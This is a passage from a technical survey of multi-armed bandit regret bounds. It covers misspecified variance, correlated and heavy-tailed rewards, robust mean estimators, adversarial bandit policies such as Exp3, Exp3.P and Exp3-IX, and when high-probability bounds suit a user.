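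The UCB-V bound is on expected regret, so it applies to the mean of both pseudo-regret and realised regret. A user who knows n can get a high-probability bound by replacing ζ ln t with 3 ln n. The pseudo-regret is then at most 24 Σ (σᵢ²/Δᵢ + 2b) ln n, except with probability of order 1/n. In the example, this bound is about 4,860, barely below the maximum of 5,000.

Audibert and colleagues also extend their tail bounds to a form of realised regret that compares the policy's rewards with the best arm's actual rewards. If there is only one best arm, the rewards that the policy earns from it appear on both sides and cancel, so after z plays of other arms the remaining noise is of order √z. If the benchmark is nμ* instead, nothing cancels and the noise is of order √n.

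### Variance larger than the policy assumes

Normal rewards have no maximum, so a policy for them typically takes the variance as an input. Fan and Glynn study what happens if the input is σ² but the true variance is σ₀². For the normal version of KL-UCB and two arms, the tail exponent of the pseudo-regret is

−σ²/σ₀²

When the true variance is σ₀², each apparent unit of evidence against an arm amounts to only σ²/σ₀² units. The policy stops choosing the best arm after ln n apparent units of evidence against it, and this evidence is misleading with probability about n^(−σ²/σ₀²) instead of 1/n.

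If the true variance σ₀² is higher than the assumed variance σ², the regret's tail is heavy enough to determine its average. Integrating the tail shows that expected regret grows roughly like n^(1 − σ²/σ₀²). If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the growth is roughly √n instead of ln n. Even a slight underestimate eventually makes expected regret grow faster than any power of ln n. The same holds for Thompson sampling with normal priors.

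The effect can take a long time to appear. In the table, two normal arms have a gap of 0.5, and the policy uses the term √(2 ln n/s), which is designed for variance 1. The table includes only runs in which the best arm's first reward is low enough to make the policy abandon that arm.

| n | Typical regret | Frequency if the variance is 1 | Frequency if the variance is 2 | Added to expected regret if the variance is 2 |
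|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 37 | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 2,800 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 55 | 1 in 230 million | 1 in 43,000 | 12 |
| 100,000,000 | 74 | 1 in 40 billion | 1 in 590,000 | 85 |

Typical regret is the same for both variances because it depends on the variance the policy assumes, so a user who looks only at typical runs could easily miss a wrong assumption. Rare failures add little to the average regret at 10,000 plays, but after 100 million plays they contribute more than typical runs do.

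Assuming too high a variance is safer, since it has the same effect as the wider exploration described in the previous section, but the user still needs an upper limit on the variance. Fan and Glynn cite a 2021 result by Ashutosh and colleagues that no policy can have logarithmic expected regret on all sub-Gaussian problems if σ may be arbitrarily large. Such a limit may not be needed if the exact shape of the distribution is known. For example, UCB1-Normal, another policy from Auer and colleagues, estimates the variance and has logarithmic expected regret if the rewards are normal.

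Fan and Glynn's result describes the probability of large pseudo-regret as n → ∞, and the growth of expected regret follows from it. The exponent also applies to realised regret for losses well above √n, because normal noise alone is extremely unlikely to cause a loss that large.

### Rewards that depend on earlier rewards

Correlated rewards have much the same effect as a misjudged variance. If each reward from an arm has correlation r with the previous one, as in the simulations described earlier, the variance of the average of s rewards is about

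(σ²/s) × (1 + r)/(1 − r)

When successive rewards from an arm have correlation r, a policy that treats them as independent underestimates the variance of their average by a factor of (1 + r)/(1 − r). This explains Fan and Glynn's lower bound of −(1 − r)/(1 + r) on the tail exponent. A correlation of one third is equivalent to doubling the variance, so expected regret grows at least roughly as fast as √n. Only the correlation in the best arm's rewards affects the exponent.

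Rewards of 0 or 1 are also vulnerable, even though their mean determines their variance. Fan and Glynn find the exact exponent for KL-UCB when each arm's rewards form a Markov chain, where the chance of a 1 depends on the previous reward from that arm. The best arm in the table has a mean of 0.8.

| Chance of 1 after a 0 | Chance of 1 after a 1 | Correlation | Exponent for gap 0.12 | Exponent for gap 0.04 |
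|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −1.41 | −1.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.825 | 0.125 | −1.06 | −0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.25 | −0.80 | −0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.375 | −0.61 | −0.49 |

Expected regret grows like a power of n when the exponent is above −1. A correlation of 0.125 is enough when the gap is 0.04.

These results assume that an arm's reward process advances only when the policy plays that arm. If the process advanced with time whether or not the arm was played, rewards from plays far apart in time would be nearly independent.

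### Why the sample mean fails for heavy-tailed rewards

Some rewards have infinite variance. For example, if a reward exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5) for every x ≥ 1, its mean is 3 but its variance is infinite. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson, 2025) mentions asset returns, the value of sales from online advertising and delays in communication networks as sources of heavy-tailed noise.

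Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, assume only that, for some ε between 0 and 1 and some number v, every arm satisfies

E[|X − μ|^(1+ε)] ≤ v

With ε = 1 this is a bound on the variance. A smaller ε allows heavier tails.

A finite variance does not guarantee the usual confidence interval around the sample mean. For example, if an arm gives a reward of 100 with probability 1 in 10,000 and 0 otherwise, its mean is 0.01 and its variance is about 1. In 100 plays, the chance of at least one nonzero reward is about 1%, and one such reward makes the average 0.99 too high. With normal rewards of the same variance, an error this large has a probability below 1 in 10²².

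In general, an interval around the sample mean that holds with probability 1 − δ must have a width of order

(v/(δs^ε))^(1/(1+ε))

so it contains a power of 1/δ instead of a logarithm. This makes it useless in a UCB policy. With ε = 1, v = 1 and the common choice δ = 1/t², the width is of order t/√s. This is at least √t, because s cannot exceed t. The interval therefore never becomes narrow, however often the policy plays the arm.

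### Robust estimates of the mean

Bubeck and colleagues replace the sample mean with estimators that a few extreme rewards cannot move far. The simplest is the truncated mean, which requires a known number u with E[|X|^(1+ε)] ≤ u. It counts the j-th reward from an arm as zero if its absolute value exceeds

(uj/ln(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε))

Truncation biases the estimate, but it limits the size of the remaining rewards, so a bound with ln(1/δ) applies to them. The threshold rises with j, so the bias shrinks as the policy collects more data. However, the threshold is centred on zero, so adding the same constant to all rewards can change the policy's choices.

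The median-of-means estimator avoids this. It divides the s rewards into k blocks of equal size, averages each block and takes the median of these averages. The argument has three steps:

1. By the weak bound for the sample mean, a block average is too high by more than a certain error with probability at most 1/4. For blocks of N rewards, this error is of order v^(1/(1+ε)) N^(−ε/(1+ε)).
2. The median is too high by more than this error only if at least half of the block averages are.
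3. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has probability at most exp(−k/8), which is at most δ if k is at least 8 ln(1/δ).

For δ = 1%, 37 blocks are enough. If each block contains 100 rewards from the arm whose reward is occasionally 100, the median is zero unless at least 19 blocks contain a reward of 100.

Once there are enough rewards to fill the blocks, both estimators give intervals with a width of order

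v^(1/(1+ε)) (ln(1/δ)/s)^(ε/(1+ε))

with u in place of v for the truncated mean. If the variance is finite, this is √(v ln(1/δ)/s), the same order as for sub-Gaussian rewards. A third method, Catoni's estimator, has better constants but requires finite variance and has to store all the rewards.

### Regret with a known moment bound

Bubeck and colleagues' robust UCB policy adds this width, with δ = 1/t², to a robust estimate. A worse arm drops out once the width is below half its gap. The expected regret is therefore of order

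Σ (v/Δᵢ)^(1/ε) ln n

on a fixed problem, and of order n^(1/(1+ε)) on the worst problem for each n, ignoring logarithms, v and K. Their published constant is too small by a factor of 2^((1+ε)/ε), because the proof only makes the width smaller than the whole gap. The order is still correct, and they prove matching lower bounds.

| ε | Fixed problem | Worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/Δ) ln n | n^0.5 |
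| 1/2 | (1/Δ²) ln n | n^0.67 |
| 1/4 | (1/Δ⁴) ln n | n^0.8 |

Burnetas and Katehakis's extension of the Lai–Robbins bound explains why small gaps lead to high regret. A consistent policy must play a worse arm about (ln n)/d times, where d is the smallest divergence between that arm's distribution and any distribution in the class with a mean of at least μ*.

Suppose that one arm always pays 0.1 and the other always pays 0, but the policy is given only the bound E[|X|^1.5] ≤ 1. Under this bound, the second arm could instead pay 100 with probability 1 in 1,000, which would also give it a mean of 0.1. The divergence between this distribution and the true one is only 0.001, so the formula requires about 1,000 ln n plays of the second arm. At n = 10,000 this is 9,200 plays and a regret of 920, even though neither arm has any noise. If the bound were E[X²] ≤ 1, the largest rare payment that could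 give the second arm a mean of 0.1 would be 10, with probability 1%, and the regret would be about 92.

These bounds are on expected regret. The intervals also give a guarantee in probability through the good-event proof used for sub-Gaussian rewards. With the truncated mean and a union bound over arms and counts, the pseudo-regret is at most of order

Σ ((u/Δᵢ)^(1/ε) ln(Kn/δ) + Δᵢ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The tail exponent of Panda and Agrawal's optimised policy is also −1 or below if it knows ε and u, so heavy-tailed rewards need not give pseudo-regret a heavier tail than normal rewards do.

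Realised regret is different, because the user receives the actual rewards and not the robust estimates. The average of |Nₙ|^(1+ε), where Nₙ is the total noise, is at most 2nv. By Markov's inequality, the noise adds at most

(2nv/δ)^(1/(1+ε))

with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 1/2, dividing δ by 100 makes this about 22 times larger. No policy can remove the power of 1/δ in general, since a single rare loss can be this large even if the policy always plays the best arm.

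Linear bandits with heavy-tailed rewards are less well understood. For d features, Tajdini and colleagues prove an upper bound of order d^((1+3ε)/(2(1+ε))) n^(1/(1+ε)) on expected regret, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a lower bound of order d^(2ε/(1+ε)) n^(1/(1+ε)). The bounds match at ε = 1, where both are of order d√n, but not for smaller ε. Several earlier papers had described a weaker upper bound as optimal. Tajdini and colleagues trace the error to a lower bound whose proof lets the noise grow with d.

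### The cost of not knowing the tail

The median-of-means estimate can be computed without knowing v or ε, but the width in the robust UCB index depends on both. They are hard to estimate from limited data because they describe rare rewards. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti and Metelli, 2026) determines how much worse the regret must be if the policy is given only ε, or neither ε nor the moment bound u.

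Suppose first that the policy knows ε = 1 but has no upper limit on u. Let its expected regret grow like n^a on fixed problems and like n^d on the worst problem, where the worst-case bound may scale with √u. Genalti and Metelli prove that

a + 2d ≥ 2

If regret on fixed problems is logarithmic, then a = 0 and d must be 1, so the worst-case bound is no better than linear, apart from factors smaller than any power of n. The best possible worst-case exponent is d = 2/3, with a = 2/3. This is because, without a limit on u, the hidden reward in the example above could be arbitrarily large and rare, so no fixed multiple of ln n plays can rule it out.

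The policy is a version of explore-then-commit that compares the arms by median-of-means. When neither parameter is known, it explores for about K^(1/3) n^(2/3) plays, plus a logarithmic number for each arm. The table gives the exponent of n in the worst-case expected regret.

| ε | ε and u known | Only ε known | Neither known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
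| 1/4 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The exponents in the last column are the best possible for policies that keep the exponent of 0.67 at ε = 1. A policy could do better at a smaller ε by accepting a worse exponent at ε = 1. As ε approaches zero, the exponent approaches 1, and no policy can guarantee sublinear regret for all ε at once.

The policy that is given neither parameter has high regret even on easy problems. For two arms and n = 10,000, it explores for 1,039 plays. With a gap of 0.5, this exploration adds 260 to the regret, compared with a typical total regret of 37 for an optimised policy that correctly assumes normal rewards with variance 1. After a million plays, the figures are about 3,320 and 55.

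Genalti and Metelli state their bounds for expected regret and assume that the policy is given n. The worst-case upper bound also holds with high probability for pseudo-regret, because the policy uses at least 8 ln(Kn³) blocks, so the probability that any of the medians has a large error is at most 2/n³. A bound on realised regret still includes the noise term with a power of 1/δ.

An assumption about the shape of the reward distribution can avoid most of this extra regret. *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2024) gives an anytime UCB policy for symmetric rewards that needs neither parameter and comes within a logarithmic factor of the rate achievable when both are known. Symmetry prevents a rare large reward from raising an arm's mean unnoticed, because any gain above the mean must be matched by an equally likely loss of the same size.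 Genalti and Metelli leave finding the weakest assumption with this effect as an open problem.

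## Rewards chosen by an adversary

The guarantees so far assume that each arm's rewards follow a probability distribution. This may be unrealistic if, for example, the arms are routes through a communication network, where delays depend on changing traffic. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer et al.) uses this example to motivate a model without statistical assumptions, in which an adversary chooses the rewards. Regret bounds for this model hold for every possible sequence of rewards.

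### The model

Most later papers use losses between 0 and 1, where a loss of ℓ is equivalent to a reward of 1 − ℓ. Before play t, the adversary sets a loss ℓᵢ,ₜ for every arm i. The policy then chooses an arm and observes only that arm's loss, Yₜ. An oblivious adversary sets all the losses before the first play, while an adaptive adversary can take the policy's earlier choices into account. Either may know how the policy works, but not how its future random choices will turn out.

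A deterministic policy such as UCB1 cannot guarantee low regret in this model. An adversary that knows the policy can give a loss of 1 to the arm the policy is about to play and 0 to all the others. Over n rounds, the policy then has a total loss of n, while at least one of the K arms has a total loss of at most n/K. Policies for adversarial bandits therefore randomize their choice of arms. If the adversary is oblivious, these choices are the only source of randomness, so the failure probability δ refers to them alone.

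### Two notions of regret

Since the arms have no fixed means, the benchmark is the arm with the lowest total loss on the run in question. Let Lᵢ = ℓᵢ,₁ + … + ℓᵢ,ₙ be the total loss of arm i. The realised regret is

R̂ₙ = (Y₁ + … + Yₙ) − minᵢ Lᵢ

The literature on adversarial bandits uses "pseudo-regret" for

maxᵢ E[(Y₁ + … + Yₙ) − Lᵢ]

This pseudo-regret is a fixed number, whereas the pseudo-regret in the earlier sections is a random sum of gaps. The maximum is outside the expectation, so the benchmark is the same arm on every run. The benchmark for realised regret may be a different arm on each run, so the average realised regret is at least as large as the pseudo-regret. Against an oblivious adversary the two are equal, because the best arm is the same on every run.

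Against an adaptive adversary, the pseudo-regret and the expected regret can differ greatly. Suppose a policy chooses between two arms by tossing a coin on every play. The adversary gives both arms a loss of 0 on the first play. After that, it gives a loss of 0 to the arm the policy chose first and 1 to the other. Over 10,000 plays, the policy's total loss is about 5,000. Each arm is the first choice on half of the runs, so each arm's total loss also averages about 5,000, and the pseudo-regret is zero. But on every run one of the arms has a total loss of 0, so the expected regret is about 5,000.

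Even realised regret does not measure how much lower the policy's total loss would have been if it had always played the best arm, because an adaptive adversary would have responded to those choices with different losses. No policy can guarantee low regret against a benchmark that includes such responses. For instance, if the first choice determines all later losses, the policy cannot recover from a bad first choice.

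### Exp3 and its loss estimates

The standard policy for adversarial bandits is Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". It estimates the losses of all arms after every play, although it sees only one of them. If it plays arm i with probability pᵢ,ₜ, its estimate is

ℓ̂ᵢ,ₜ = ℓᵢ,ₜ/pᵢ,ₜ if it plays arm i, and 0 otherwise

The importance-weighted estimate of an arm's loss is ℓ/p when the arm is played and 0 otherwise, where ℓ is the loss and p is the probability of playing the arm. It is correct on average, since p × ℓ/p = ℓ, but its variance is ℓ²(1 − p)/p, which grows like 1/p as p shrinks. For an arm with a loss of 0.5 and a probability of 1%, the estimate is 50 in about one round in a hundred and 0 in the others, with a standard deviation of about 5.

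Exp3 adds up these estimates and plays each arm with probability proportional to exp(−η × its estimated total loss so far). The learning rate η > 0 controls how quickly the policy turns away from arms that look bad. Let L̂ᵢ be the estimated total loss of arm i after n plays. On every run and for every arm j,

(Y₁ + … + Yₙ) − L̂ⱼ ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) Σᵢ L̂ᵢ

The estimates are correct on average and no arm can lose more than n, so taking expectations bounds the pseudo-regret by (ln K)/η + ηnK/2. With η = √(2 ln K/(nK)), this equals

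√(2nK ln K)

For ten arms and 100,000 plays, the bound is 2,146.

### How Exp3 can have linear regret

On a single run, the regret against arm j exceeds the right-hand side of the inequality above by at most L̂ⱼ − Lⱼ. The regret can therefore be very large only if some estimated losses are much too high. Lattimore and Szepesvári construct a two-armed problem on which this happens. In the first half of the run, arm 1 always has loss 0 and arm 2 always has loss x, where x is between 1/4 and 1/2. In the second half, arm 1 always has loss 1 and arm 2 always has loss 0. For large n and a suitable x, the realised regret of Exp3 is at least n/4 with probability above 1/131.

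The example can be checked for n = 100,000, with η as above and a suitable x close to 0.4. Each play of arm 2 in the first half adds x divided by the arm's current probability to its estimated loss. This lowers the probability, so the next play adds more. After about 13,000 rounds the probability is down to 1 in 800,000, and the policy has a 4.6% chance of playing arm 2 again before the halfway point. If it does, that play adds 0.4 × 800,000 = 320,000 to the estimated loss of arm 2. In the second half, the estimated loss of arm 1 rises by only about 1 per round, so arm 2 still has the higher estimated loss when the run ends.

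| | Most runs (95.4%) | Bad runs (4.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss of arm 2 in the first half | 5,160 | 325,000 |
| Total loss of the policy | 5,400 | 50,300 |
| Total loss of arm 2, the best arm | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Realised regret | −14,600 | 30,300 |

On most runs, the policy underestimates the loss of arm 2, so it switches to arm 2 early in the second half. On these runs it does better than either arm alone, because it plays arm 1 while arm 1 is good and arm 2 for most of the time that arm 2 is good. The average regret over all runs is about −12,500, well below the bound of 527 for two arms. A bound on expected regret therefore allows linear regret on a constant fraction of runs, as long as the regret on other runs is far enough below zero. With fixed reward distributions, the sum of the gaps cannot be negative, so by Markov's inequality such a bound rules out linear regret on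 a constant fraction of runs.

The example uses a later version of Exp3 without forced exploration. The original policy also chooses an arm uniformly at random on a fraction of plays of order 1/√n. No probability can then fall much below 1/√n, so no estimate can be much above √n. Auer and colleagues calculate that the regret might still be as large as n^(3/4), which is about 5,600 for 100,000 plays. *Bias no more* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2020) attributes the linear regret to the original Exp3, but the example it cites applies only to the later version.

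### Exp3.P

Auer and colleagues modified Exp3 to obtain a high-probability bound. Their policy, Exp3.P, works with rewards and adds a bonus of

α/(pᵢ,ₜ√(nK)), with α = 2√ln(Kn/δ)

to the estimate for each arm on every play, whether or not it plays that arm. The bonus is largest for arms with a low probability, whose estimates have the highest variance. With the bonuses, the estimated total reward of each arm becomes an upper confidence bound on its true total, as in a UCB policy. Exp3.P also plays uniformly at random on a fraction 2√(3K ln K/(5n)) of plays, which limits the size of the estimates.

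With probability at least 1 − δ, its realised regret is at most

4√(Kn ln(Kn/δ)) + 4√((5/3)Kn ln K) + 8 ln(Kn/δ)

For K = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 1%, the regret bound is about 25,150, and the policy chooses an arm uniformly at random on about 2,350 plays. These random choices continue at the same rate throughout the run, which is wasteful if most arms are bad.

### Implicit exploration

Researchers widely believed that high-probability bounds required such forced exploration. In *Explore no more*, Gergely Neu proved that they do not. The policy, Exp3-IX, is Exp3 with a constant γ > 0 in the denominator of the estimate:

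ℓ̃ᵢ,ₜ = ℓᵢ,ₜ/(pᵢ,ₜ + γ) if it plays arm i, and 0 otherwise

The estimate can never exceed 1/γ. In the two-armed example with γ = η/2, playing arm 2 when its probability is 1 in 800,000 would add only about 304 to its estimated loss, compared with 320,000 under Exp3. But adding γ also biases the estimate, whose average is ℓp/(p + γ), below the true loss. This bias favours arms with low probabilities and keeps the policy returning to them, hence the name "implicit exploration" (IX).

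The idea comes from *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations*, where Kocák, Neu and colleagues (2014) describe it as "merely pretending to explore". They used it to bound expected regret when a play also reveals the losses of some other arms. In *Bandits on Graphs and Structures*, Valko (2016) explains that regret then depends on the size of the largest set of arms in which no arm reveals another's loss. If 100 news feeds draw on only ten sources, and one play reveals the losses of all feeds with the same source, the regret is of order √(10n) instead of √(100n), ignoring logarithms.

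### The proof for Exp3-IX

The main step is to show that, with high probability, no arm's estimated total loss is much higher than its true total loss. For one arm on a given play, ℓ is the loss, ℓ̂ is the ordinary estimate of it and ℓ̃ is the modified estimate.

1. Because ℓ is at most 1, 2γℓ̃ is at most z/(1 + z/2) with z = 2γℓ̂. For any z ≥ 0, this is at most ln(1 + z), so exp(2γℓ̃) ≤ 1 + 2γℓ̂.
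2. The ordinary estimate is correct on average. Given the past, the average of exp(2γℓ̃) is therefore at most 1 + 2γℓ, which is at most exp(2γℓ).
3. Let Zₜ be the exponential of 2γ times the amount by which the estimated total loss exceeds the true total after t plays. By step 2, its expected next value is never above its current value, which makes it a supermartingale. It starts at 1, so its mean after n plays is at most 1.
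4. By Markov's inequality, Zₙ reaches K/δ with probability at most δ/K. A union bound covers all K arms.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm therefore satisfies

L̃ᵢ − Lᵢ ≤ ln(K/δ)/(2γ)

where L̃ᵢ is the sum of the modified estimates. No assumption about the adversary enters the proof beyond losses between 0 and 1, so the result holds for adaptive adversaries too.

The regret bound follows from the same inequality as for Exp3, with an extra term for the bias. On every run, the regret against arm j is at most

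(ln K)/η + (L̃ⱼ − Lⱼ) + (η/2 + γ) Σᵢ L̃ᵢ

All the estimates have a positive sign here, so only overestimates can do harm, and the supermartingale argument limits those. With η = 2γ = √(2 ln K/(Kn)), *Explore no more* concludes that

R̂ₙ ≤ 2√(2Kn ln K) + (√(2Kn/ln K) + 1) ln(2/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The parameters do not involve δ, so one policy satisfies the bound for every δ. Integrating over δ, as for the other bounds with ln(1/δ), limits the expected realised regret even against an adaptive adversary. The Exp3 bound covers only pseudo-regret in that case.

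### Comparing the bounds

For K = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 1%, the theorem bounds the regret by 9,235. The published factor in front of ln(2/δ) is about twice as large as necessary. Substituting the parameters into the last line of the proof gives a factor of √(Kn/(2 ln K)) + 1, which lowers the bound to about 6,770.

A policy tuned to one value of δ can do slightly better, because its bound grows only with √ln(1/δ). For this case, *Explore no more* compares Exp3-IX with a later analysis of Exp3.P by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi. Both bounds have the form C√(Kn ln(K/δ)), with C = 5.15 for Exp3.P and C = 2√2 ≈ 2.83 for Exp3-IX.

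| Bound | Parameters depend on δ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3.P, original theorem | Yes | 25,150 |
| Exp3.P, constant 5.15 | Yes | 13,540 |
| Exp3-IX, published theorem | No | 9,235 |
| Exp3-IX, constant 2√2 | Yes | 7,430 |

The formula with 2√2 is also a simplification. Choosing η = 2γ to minimise the bound in the proof at δ = 1% gives about 6,300. For fixed K and δ, the original Exp3.P bound is of order √(n ln n) and the other three are of order √n, so the improvements since 2002 are smaller constants and the removal of a factor of √ln n.

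With parameters that shrink over time, Exp3-IX can run without n being set in advance, and its bound rises to about 13,060. Auer and colleagues had already proved a high-probability bound for an anytime policy in this setting, Exp3.P.1, which restarts Exp3.P with a doubled horizon, although *Explore no more* presents the Exp3-IX result as the first. At n = 100,000 the Exp3.P.1 bound is above 170,000, which is more than any policy can lose, so the Exp3-IX bound is still the first useful one of its kind at this scale.

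### An experiment with a change halfway through

Neu tested Exp3, Exp3.P and Exp3-IX on ten arms over a million plays. Every loss was 0 or 1, with these means:

| Arms | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Arm 9 is the best in the first half, but arm 10 has the lowest total loss. A policy that stayed with arm 9 throughout would have a regret of about 50,000, while one that switched to arm 10 exactly halfway would have a regret of about −100,000.

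Neu ran each policy 50 times at each of a range of learning rates, from a hundredth to a hundred times the theoretical value. Exp3-IX had much lower regret than Exp3.P, and it adapted to the change over a wider range of learning rates than Exp3 did. The experiment gives little evidence about rare failures, since an event with a probability of 1% would be absent from 61% of such sets of 50 runs. It also used only an oblivious adversary. In several experiments, Exp3-IX still played every arm about √n times although no rule forced it to, and Neu left open whether this much exploration is necessary.

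When the best arm changes over time, a benchmark that can also switch arms is harder to match than one fixed arm. *Explore no more* gives a variant of Exp3-IX whose regret against benchmarks with at most S switches is of order √(KnS), up to logarithmic factors. For one switch, ten arms, 100,000 plays and δ = 1%, the bound is about 18,900.

### How much the bounds can still improve

*Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (2016) shows that the high-probability bounds for Exp3.P and Exp3-IX can't be improved much. One remaining question was whether the factor ln K is necessary. Audibert and Bubeck (2010), in *Regret Bounds and Minimax Policies under Partial Monitoring*, removed it for oblivious adversaries and conjectured that it can't be removed for expected regret against adaptive ones.

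*An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (2026) settles the question for high-probability bounds. The paper studies policies that choose m of the K arms on each play, so m = 1 is the ordinary bandit problem. In that case, for any policy, any small enough δ and any large enough n, some adaptive adversary makes the regret at least

c√(Kn(ln K + ln(1/δ)))

with probability at least δ, where c is a positive constant. Exp3-IX tuned to δ matches this up to a constant. An adaptive adversary is therefore strictly harder to play against than an oblivious one, by a factor of about √ln K when δ is fixed.

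### Smaller bounds when the best arm has low losses

The worst case assumes that even the best arm may have high losses. Lee and colleagues replace n by the total loss L* of the best arm. With probability at least 1 − δ, their policy has a regret of order

√(KL* ln(K/δ)) + K ln(K/δ)

up to further logarithms. If the best arm loses only 1,000 in 100,000 plays, the first term is ten times smaller than in the worst-case bound. Implicit exploration can also achieve bounds of this kind for ordinary bandits, as they acknowledge. But their method also yields bounds that depend on how much the losses vary over time, which Neu had left as an open problem.

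Their policy uses the ordinary unbiased estimates and changes the learning rate instead. Each arm has its own learning rate and a threshold for 1/p, initially 2K, where p is the probability of choosing that arm. Whenever 1/p exceeds the threshold, the policy sets the new threshold to 2/p and multiplies the arm's learning rate by e^(1/ln n). No probability may fall below 1/n, so the increases together multiply each arm's rate by at most about 4.2.

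A higher learning rate lets an arm recover faster if it starts to do well after a long period of high losses. Raising the rate also adds a negative term to the regret bound, proportional to the largest value 1/p has reached, where p is the probability of choosing the arm. The random errors in the estimates are also large when 1/p is large, so the negative term can cancel them. To prove this, Lee and colleagues strengthen Freedman's inequality, which bounds a sum of random errors in terms of their variance and maximum size. Their version allows the limit on each error to depend on what happened earlier in the run.

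*Adversarial Bandit Optimization with Globally Bounded Perturbations to Linear Losses* (2026) uses the strengthened inequality to derive a tighter bound for a related problem. But its errors have a fixed maximum size, and the paper bounds their variance only by the square of that maximum. The standard extension of Hoeffding's inequality to dependent errors would give a smaller bound.

Both methods extend to Markov decision processes, where each choice also affects the situations the learner faces later. Lee and colleagues prove the first high-probability bound in terms of L* for this setting. *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2026) adapts implicit exploration to rewards. Adding γ only to the denominator would underestimate rewards and make rarely played actions look worse, so the paper also adds 3γ/2 to the numerator. The total estimated reward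 then falls short of the true total by at most ln(1/δ)/γ with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Linear losses

In the adversarial linear bandit, each action is a vector of d numbers. On each play, the adversary chooses a new vector, unknown to the policy, and the loss is the inner product of this vector and the policy's action. If the set of actions is infinite, one can take a union bound over a grid that covers the set, but the number of grid points must be exponential in d. The logarithm of this number is of order d, which adds a factor of about √d to the regret.

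Lee and colleagues found the first efficient policy with a high-probability regret bound of order √n for general action sets, ignoring logarithms and d. *Return of the bias* (Zimmert and Lattimore, 2022) improved the dependence on d by going back to biased estimates. The added bias produces a negative term in the regret bound, as the increasing learning rates do, but works in more cases. One of the paper's policies has regret of order d√(n ln(n/δ)) against an adaptive adversary with probability at least 1 − δ. No policy can achieve a better order for general action sets, up to logarithms, even against an oblivious adversary.

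Some action sets allow a better rate than d√n. When the action set consists of all vectors of length at most 1, policies have existed since 2012 whose expected regret against a fixed benchmark is of order √(dn), ignoring logarithms. *Curvature-Matched Exploration* (Mayo, 2026) achieves the same order for realised regret with high probability, against adaptive adversaries and without knowing n. For d = 100, this is ten times smaller than d√n, ignoring constants and logarithms.

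| Policy | Actions | Order of high-probability bound | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | General set | d^(7/2)√n | Yes |
| Zimmert and Lattimore, first policy | General set | d²√n | Yes |
| Zimmert and Lattimore, second policy | General set | d√n | No known method |
| Mayo | Length at most 1 | √(dn) | Yes |

Mayo avoids the grid by using the curvature of the sphere. Let e be the action with the lowest estimated total loss so far. Any other action v of length 1 has a higher estimated total loss, and the difference is proportional to the squared distance between v and e. This squared distance also limits the variance of the estimated difference, so the comparison is very noisy only for actions whose estimated loss is already much higher. The policy occasionally shrinks its accumulated loss estimate by a quarter, which adds a negative term proportional to the squared distance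 and cancels the noise for all actions at once.

The policy also uses a form of implicit exploration. When it explores, which happens with probability p, it divides by p + νY² instead of p, where Y is the observed loss and ν is a tuning parameter. The estimates therefore have almost no bias when losses are small, and large losses observed on rare exploratory plays cannot produce extreme estimates.

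## When a high-probability bound is the right thing to ask for

Burtini and colleagues recommend high-probability bounds for medicine and finance, where the stakes are high. They write that a policy whose results vary too much is unacceptable in practice even if it has the lowest expected regret. Simchi-Levi and colleagues compare designing a policy for expected regret alone to choosing an investment portfolio by its expected return alone. The argument behind these remarks has four premises:

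1. The user runs the policy once or only a few times.
2. A large loss does more harm than many small losses with the same total.
3. Regret is the loss that matters to the user.
4. A limit on an upper quantile of regret is enough to address the concern.

If all four hold, the user should ask for a high-probability bound, but each of them can fail.

### One run or many

Over many independent runs, total regret is close to the number of runs times the expected regret. The earlier explore-then-commit policies, which play each arm 72 or 148 times, have mean regrets of 43 and 74. Over 1,000 runs, their expected totals are about 42,700 and 74,000. The policy with 72 plays per arm has the higher total only if it commits to the wrong arm at least eight times, which has a probability of about 1 in 12,000. It is the better choice for a user who can pool this many runs, despite its rare large losses.

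Pooling does not always help. Runs can fail together if they share a cause of failure, such as a sudden change in all the rewards. The gains may also go to different people from those who bear the losses. For example, patients in a failed trial do not benefit from successful trials elsewhere.

Even when an algorithm will run only once, someone with linear utility, who values every extra unit of reward equally, should minimise expected regret. The argument for high-probability bounds therefore depends on whether large losses are disproportionately worse than small ones.

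### Losses that hurt more than in proportion

High stakes alone do not make large losses disproportionately bad. If a health service counts every patient equally, its utility is linear in the number of patients harmed. It is therefore indifferent between one trial that gives 10,000 patients the worse treatment and 100 trials that each give it to 100 patients.

Many decisions have a loss threshold. An investment fund closes once it has lost its capital, and a hospital may abandon a programme after one disastrous trial. The user then cares about the probability that the loss exceeds the threshold, and a high-probability bound limits that probability directly.

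The explore-then-commit example shows how large the extra harm must be to change the choice. Suppose that a wrong commitment causes additional harm worth H units of regret. Adding H times the probability of a wrong commitment to the expected regret gives the following result:

| Additional harm H | Best number of plays of each arm |
|---|---|
| Below 8,500 | 72 |
| 8,500 to 144,000 | 104 |
| Above 144,000 | 148 |

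Committing to the wrong arm already adds nearly 5,000 to the regret. To justify playing each arm 104 times, the additional harm from a wrong commitment has to be about 1.7 times that loss. To justify 148 plays of each arm, it has to be 29 times that loss.

### Low regret with volatile rewards

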